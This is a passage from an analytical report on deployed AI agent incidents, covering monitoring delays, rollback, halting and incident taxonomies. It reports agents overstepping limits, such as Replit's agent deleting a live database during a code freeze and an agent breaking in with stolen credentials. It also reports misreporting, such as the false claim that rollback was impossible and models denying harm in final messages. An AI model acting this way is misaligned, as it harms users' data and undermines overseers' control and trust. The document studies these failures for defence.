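At the new rate, about 21 harmful acts happen in that time. If one harmful act in ten is irreversible, each action has a 0.0003 chance of causing irreversible harm, and the chance that at least one does so before the alarm is:

1 − 0.9997⁷¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

The 7,100 figure is pessimistic. The guarantee holds for any kind of data but is very loose for events this rare, so actual false alarms would be millions of actions apart. Lowering the threshold to about 2.1 would produce roughly one false alarm per 10,000 actions and shorten the delay considerably. The table compares the two settings and varies two other assumptions.

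| Invented case | Average delay in actions | Harmful acts before the alarm | Chance that at least one is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed threshold, rate rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000 | 7,100 | 21 | 88% |
| The same, but the monitor misses half of the harmful acts | 14,200 | 43 | 99% |
| The same as the first case, but the rate rises to 30 per 1,000 | 125 | 4 | 31% |
| Lower threshold, rate rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000 | 1,300 | 4 | 32% |

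Even with the lower threshold, irreversible harm comes before the alarm about a third of the time. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, staff will investigate about one false alarm a day and may stop taking alarms seriously.

The calculation assumes that the company knows both rates in advance, that the rate changes suddenly and that each action is independent. An agent that repeats the same mistake a hundred times in a minute breaks the last assumption. The alarm would then sound after far fewer actions, but the agent could already have done the damage.

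Real agents also leave evidence of errors that nobody uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through a run, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude annotated the runs. Because the study covered only failures, the figures don't show how often agents catch their errors in time.

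### When there is no drift to detect

A test for change cannot help if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The storage agent might delete the company's only backups on the first day it is allowed to delete anything. The monitor would have no earlier record to compare with until after the backups were gone.

A test for drift also can't detect a constant fault. If a payment agent misreads one invoice in 2,000 from the start, it will still do so in its third year, and the monitor's baseline will include those errors. The company would do better to set a limit on wrong payments and investigate whenever the agent exceeds it, whether or not the number is rising.

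New permissions can make an agent's previously harmless behaviour harmful. Suppose the storage agent tries to delete a backup folder once in every 1,000 actions, and for months the storage service refuses and records an error. Then an engineer widens the agent's access, and the next attempt succeeds. A monitor that counts attempts shows no drift, because the agent attempts deletion as often as before. A monitor that counts lost folders shows a change only after a folder is lost. Reading the recorded errors before widening the agent's access would have given an earlier warning.

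### The Replit database

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means available, or nobody can do so in time to prevent harm. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible if a backup exists and someone knows how to restore it. A widely reported deletion in July 2025 seemed irreversible for a while because the agent that caused it gave its user false information.

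Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

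Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting that it had "destroyed all production data". The agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, for the same reason that Anthropic had to retract its claims about Claude's beliefs.

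The system's contribution is much clearer. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live data. Lemkin hadn't realised this. He also had no way to enforce the freeze, which existed only as instructions to the model. SaaStr says the agent kept making unauthorised changes during freezes. If some of those changes came before the deletion, as seems likely, the agent hadn't drifted. It was ignoring the freeze as it had before, but with a far more destructive command.

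The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the app to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Replit had already stated in its introductory documentation that rollbacks covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have guessed and stated the guess as fact. Whether the agent lied or guessed, Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it and started again from nothing. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known then what he knew afterwards.

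Heise reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work despite the recovery, though he described the app as a demonstration. Incident records can also misstate whether harm was reversible. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", so a researcher who relied on it would count a recovered database as an irreversible loss.

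Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit also gave the agent access to the missing documentation. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it protects live data even from an agent that ignores instructions.

Recovery also has a deadline. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists 7 days of history for live databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. If a Core user was wrongly told, as Lemkin was, that their data could not be restored, and believed it for eight days before checking, they would no longer be able to restore it.

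### Approval and delayed execution

The obvious remedy is to require more approval for actions that are harder to undo. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting agents take low-risk actions automatically, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence on screen, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also grades safeguards by reversibility, but it assigns whole fields of work to each tier, placing healthcare under irreversible harm and code deployment under significant but recoverable harm. That is too coarse for an agent with mixed duties. A coding agent could delete a database that has no backup, and a hospital's agent spends much of its time on tasks that are easy to undo.

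Syed and colleagues also list approval fatigue as a weakness of designs that rely on a person. Suppose 71 of the storage agent's 7,100 actions before the alarm are irreversible, and on average about two of those are harmful. A manager who reviews only the 71 and stops 90% of the harmful ones reduces the chance of irreversible harm from 88% to about 19%. If she has to approve all 7,100 and fatigue means she stops only 30% of the harmful ones, the chance falls only to about 77%. These catch rates are invented, but Microsoft's red team did find people approving requests without much thought.

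Delaying execution gives people more time to intervene without asking them to approve every action. The storage service could accept the agent's deletion requests but wait 24 hours before carrying them out. At 10,000 actions a day, the 7,100-action detection delay lasts about 17 hours, so a monitor that counted deletion requests would usually raise the alarm before the service carried out the first harmful deletion requested after the change. Someone would then have to cancel the pending deletions promptly.

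The 17-hour figure is an average, so some alarms would still come too late. Waiting also wouldn't help with a steady fault unless someone inspected the queue, because no alarm would sound. And many tasks can't wait a day. A customer service agent that held every reply for 24 hours would be of little use, even though a sent email is harder to take back than a deleted file.

### Rollback

In its January 2026 request, NIST asked to what extent people already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for agents' unwanted actions. It did not define the terms, but a negation is presumably a new action that cancels an old one, such as a refund. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which are the hardest changes to roll back.

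For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

In another reported case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

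A restored agent may also repeat what it has already done. It can pay a supplier, be rolled back to a state with no record of the payment, and pay again. Conventional software attaches an identifier to each request so that the bank can reject duplicates. But a model writes each request from scratch, and the second version may not match the first. The scaffold could prevent duplicate payments by generating the identifier from the invoice number and storing it outside the state that the rollback restores.

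Partial rollbacks can also cause problems. Replit warns that restoring a database doesn't restore the app's code, and rolling back the app doesn't restore the database. A user who restores only one could end up with code written for different tables than the ones in the database.

### Stopping the agent quickly

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room* page, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. Two months earlier, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) had reported a much slower response.

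The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop the job, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem. At 10,000 actions a day, the storage agent would take about four more actions before it stopped. If stopping it took 2.5 hours, the agent would take about 1,040 more actions, with a 27% chance of at least one more irreversible harm. Fast halting is therefore worthwhile, but it can't undo irreversible harm from the 7,100 actions taken before the alarm.

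The system also can't undo a command that has already deleted a database, or recall a payment. Programs that an agent has started may keep running after the model stops producing output. OpenAI's own agents, for example, left scripts behind to report on the scorer. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, so a company that rents a model needs its own stop control outside the conversation. Summer Yue discovered this need when her agent kept deleting emails.

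### Harm from reversible steps

Most of these remedies depend on someone recognising which actions are irreversible, but an agent can cause irreversible harm without taking any action that looks irreversible. Suppose the storage agent is cutting costs again and shortens how long the company keeps old backups from 28 days to 7, which anyone could reverse by changing the setting back. Two days later, it renames a folder, and the nightly backup program, which looks for the old name, starts skipping it. The next day, the agent deletes some files from that folder while several earlier backups are still available.

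A manager reviewing each request separately might reasonably approve all three. Less than a week later, the last backup containing the files expires, and a rollback can no longer restore them. No agent acts on the day the backup expires, so there is no action to approve, delay or halt.

Nobody can review every combination of actions in advance, but the company could check that its files remain recoverable. Before each deletion or backup expiry, ordinary software could confirm that another restorable copy exists, and keep the old one if it doesn't. That would save the files without anyone having to work out whether the agent had drifted. It would protect only the files the company had set the software to check, and it wouldn't help with a leaked contract, because keeping copies can't restore secrecy.

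## The same incidents classified under different frameworks

When an agent loses a company's files, the heading under which the company records the incident depends on the framework it follows. The table applies five frameworks to Replit's deleted database, Summer Yue's deleted emails, the attack on a software maintainer during AISI's test, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The last column sorts the incidents by agent component (perception, reasoning, action or memory), using a model by Wong and Saade that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes.

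| Incident | NIST's three classes | OWASP's Top 10 | Six agencies | DeepMind | Wong and Saade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Uncompromised model | ASI10, rogue agents* | Design and configuration | Mistake or misalignment | Action |
| Email deletion | Uncompromised model | ASI02, tool misuse | Privilege | Mistake | Memory |
| AISI test | Uncompromised model | ASI10, rogue agents | Behaviour | Misalignment | Reasoning |
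| Hugging Face break-in | Uncompromised model | ASI10, rogue agents | Structural | Misalignment | Reasoning |

The asterisk marks the one placement that Sotiropoulos and colleagues made themselves, in the launch post for their framework. The others are inferences from the published definitions, and a careful reader could place several of them differently. Claw Times reports that in April OWASP mapped eight incidents from early 2026 to both of its top-ten lists, so OWASP may have its own code for the emails.

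NIST's column has the same entry four times. That would happen often, judging by *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which collected public reports of agent incidents and rebuilt many of them offline. Of the 72 incidents in its main catalogue that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. OWASP's column has three rogue agents, but the six agencies would count none, because they use "rogue agent" only for compromised agents.

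The frameworks mostly agree that AISI's test exposed a problem in the model. They disagree about whether to attribute the Hugging Face incident to the agents or to the channel between them. Wang and colleagues tested the channel with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests on a shared message board when a configuration file listed it. None did when the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, although the board was still running. This result supports placing the start of the incident under the agencies' structural heading, but the researchers could not recreate the break-in itself.

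### Was Replit's agent rogue?

The Replit row is one of the two where the frameworks differ most. OWASP's heading places the fault in the agent, while "design and configuration" places it in the use of one database for both testing and the live site. The incident's DeepMind category depends on whether the agent knew its command would destroy live data.

In Wang and colleagues' version, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Agents built on current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

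That result supports the agencies' heading, but the outcome also depended on the model. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 repeated sessions. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside commercial coding products, neither deleted anything, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. The rebuild may also differ from what happened at Replit, because it makes the deletion a side effect of running tests.

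An agent that does damage by accident may still give a false account of it. Across the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions. The original agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible therefore does not settle whether the damage was accidental.

A log of what the model had read before the deletion would help distinguish a mistake from misalignment, but it might not be enough. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two models, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard. In all 164, it acted without first mentioning the hazard in its own text. A better test would be to restore the original model and rerun the job with an explicit warning that the command will destroy live data. The deletion was probably a mistake if the agent stops, but misalignment becomes more plausible if it carries on.

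Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the incidents that each model had repeated most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions when given a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning worked less well on the other models. When given an irrelevant note of the same length instead, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and no change the researchers tried made much difference.

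The defence depends on how the incident is classified. For rogue agents, OWASP mainly recommends isolation, monitoring and rapid containment. If the incident was a design fault, the defence is to separate the databases, as Replit did. If it was a mistake, the defence is a warning at the moment of action. If it was misalignment, the defence is retraining backed by access controls. Replit could separate the databases without knowing which classification was right, but the model's developer would need to know before retraining the model.

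### What the email agent could still see

The frameworks also classify the email incident differently, but the missing information is simpler here. To choose between these classifications, someone would need the exact text the model received just before the first deletion and the text it received after Yue told it to stop.

If compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval, "memory" and "mistake" are the right categories, and the defence is to store users' rules outside the summary and add them back after each compaction. If the instruction was still in the agent's context, the agent disregarded it. DeepMind's category would then probably change to misalignment and OWASP's to rogue agents, and the developer would have a reason to retrain the model.

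The incident's classifications under tool misuse and privilege don't depend on that text. Yue wanted suggestions, but the agent's account had permission to delete emails. Removing that permission, or requiring approval outside the conversation for each deletion, would have protected the emails in either case.

Simulations of the incident have not shown what Yue's agent could see. In the version by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions, though the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 11%. In the earlier experiment, gpt-oss-120b did make unapproved deletions after compaction. The two results don't conflict, because the experiments used different models and different simulated inboxes.

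### Translating one framework into another

These disagreements would matter less if people could translate one framework's categories into another's. A crosswalk attempts this by listing the nearest equivalent of each category in other frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the taxonomy of Eticas, an AI auditing company, with 18 laws, standards and research frameworks.

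Eticas's own auditors made the comparison by hand, grading each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The summary table counts a category as strongly covered if at least one of its subcategories has an exact or close match, which is a generous rule.

Only 5 of the 18 frameworks have a strong match for the agentic AI category. Two others, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, have a weaker match, and the remaining 11 have none. By comparison, 12 frameworks have a strong match for bias and fairness. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since legislators and standards bodies wrote most of these documents before companies widely deployed agents.

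The number of matches alone is weak support for that explanation, because environmental impact has only four strong matches, one fewer than agentic AI, and is not a new concern. Which frameworks match is stronger evidence. Agentic AI has strong matches in OWASP's list and two other frameworks written for agents, as well as in two research taxonomies, but it has only a weak match in the EU AI Act and none in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

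A law may cover a harm even when the crosswalk lists no match for it. For example, a regulator could treat the Replit deletion as a failure of robustness or human oversight under a law that has no category for agents. The crosswalk does show that a company would struggle to find the right provision by looking up "agent". It doesn't report how often a second group of auditors would choose the same matches.

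Lazer and colleagues compared security frameworks and individual defences by the layer they protect, the threats they cover and their limitations. They found that many defences protect what agents read and how they reason, but that those for restricting actions and securing interaction among agents are less mature. No single framework connected an agent's autonomy, the risks over its life cycle and controls that operate while it runs. This is a judgement from reading the literature, but the table of incidents gives it some support. Wong and Saade's model has no layer for messages between agents, so the Hugging Face message board does not fit any of its layers.

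*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale to measure such gaps. It ranks OWASP's agentic work first, with 65.3% coverage, but its abstract says that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which seems to contradict that figure. The two statements are consistent if scores run from 1 to 3, because 65.3% would then be an average of 1.96, just below the study's threshold of 2. But on that scale a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, so the percentages probably overstate the coverage of all 16.

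### How often raters agree

Two people using the same framework may still classify an incident differently. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna relabel the 72 harmful incidents without showing it the existing labels. In 66 cases (91.7%), the new and existing labels agreed on whether there was an attacker. Since most of the incidents had no attacker, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, so kappa is only 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed on the root cause in 55 cases, with a kappa of 0.70.

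The existing labels came mainly from two other language models. Agreement between those two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm to 0.88 on the type of adversary. Language models may share misconceptions, so these figures could overstate how reliable the labels are.

Human raters agreed closely in two studies of failures in AI cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for raters who used a shared rulebook to sort 31 incidents into four root causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for root causes, but that was the best of several rounds. Its raters could also consult the discussions of the engineers who handled each incident. Someone classifying an agent's misconduct from a news story has much less information.

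Agreement was lower in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, agreement was acceptable for the kind of harm but only moderate for how the system failed. Averages can also hide categories with low agreement. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled how organisations responded to incidents, and kappa was 0.76 overall but 0.17 for one of the 32 subcategories.

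Raters can agree perfectly on how to classify incidents even when some fit more than one category. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second rater chose the same class as the author for all 20 incidents but identified four as ambiguous. Two of these involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. They were hallucinations by mechanism and cases of legal liability by consequence.

*The Agent Incident Registry*, which applies OWASP's codes to agent incidents, reports no figure for agreement between labelers. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested the robustness of OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks for language model applications by having three language models vote on how to classify 6,639 incidents. Some incidents were too ambiguous for the three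 models to agree on.

### One label, several labels or separate fields

When each incident gets one primary category, the category totals add up to the number of incidents, but they depend heavily on the rule for choosing the category. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assigns an incident to its single-agent layer if a correctly designed agent loop would have prevented it, and to its oversight layer if a person was in a position to intervene but lacked the capacity or authority. An incident can easily meet both conditions.

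Engineers who label an incident with a single cause can also miss a useful repair. Wang and colleagues reran harmful steps with one thing changed at a time, such as adding a warning or removing pressure from the task. They found at least one cause in 118 of 208 harmful sessions. In 62 sessions, two or more different changes would each have at least halved the harm.

Giving an incident only one label can make a liability dispute all or nothing. Suppose an insurance policy covers configuration errors but excludes defects in the model. On the same facts, classifying the Replit loss as "design and configuration" would favour the customer, while classifying it as "rogue agent" would favour the insurer.

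Allowing several labels per incident avoids that forced choice. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives 350 of its 451 classified records more than one OWASP code. It assigns 964 codes in total, so adding up the categories would count more than twice as many incidents as there were. A category's share also grows if coders assign codes more freely. In the insurance dispute, each side could point to the label that suits it.

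Coders may also disagree more about the extra labels. *The CASE Framework* measured the overlap between its coders' secondary codes as the number both chose divided by the number either chose, and found an average of 0.173. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders reached an average overlap of 0.71, but on only five incidents.

Giving an incident more labels doesn't necessarily help an engineer fix it. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after a user approves it, which fits several OWASP categories but none precisely. In one reconstruction of such an incident, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when software checked at every call that the tool's description had not changed. An engineer would need to know that the description had changed, which a list of broad categories might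 not include.

A taxonomy with separate fields can record several facts about an incident instead of assigning it a single label. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) already separated a system's goal, its technology and the cause of its failure. For agents, the most useful fields are probably cause, component, conduct and reversibility.

| Incident | Cause | Components involved | Conduct | Reversibility |
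|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | No attacker; the agent's knowledge is unclear | Model, shared database, unenforced freeze | Deleted live data and gave false information about recovery | Recovered by rollback |
| Email deletion | No attacker; compaction probably removed a rule | Model, memory, delete permission | Deleted emails without approval | Unclear |
| AISI test | No attacker; evidence favours misalignment | Model, open internet access | Submitted malicious code and used fake accounts | No real-world harm, according to AISI |
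| Hugging Face break-in | No attacker; a tendency to cheat and group influence | Models, shared package service | Broke in with stolen credentials | Keys replaceable, secrecy of exposed data not |

Recording more fields takes extra work and leaves many blanks. *The Agent Incident Registry* left reversibility out of its analysis because too few sources covered it, and for 390 of its 487 records, the sources gave no information on whether safeguards had worked. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Each added field also gives labellers another chance to disagree. Wang and colleagues had two language models label incidents in six fields, and the models differed on at least one field for 134 incidents, more than half the total.

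Separate fields are still best for engineering because they show which parts someone could change. They also help with liability if the record includes who controlled each component, though a court or insurer would still have to decide how much each party owes. For counting incidents, a registry could use conduct as its main field, since people can usually see from logs what an agent did before they can explain it. The registry would need a few broad types of conduct, or nearly every incident would have its own category.

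The entries for cause and reversibility should carry dates, because both can change. Anthropic withdrew its explanation of its models' attacks after two months. Replit's database would have been recorded as permanently lost on the day the agent reported it, and as recovered once Lemkin tried the rollback.
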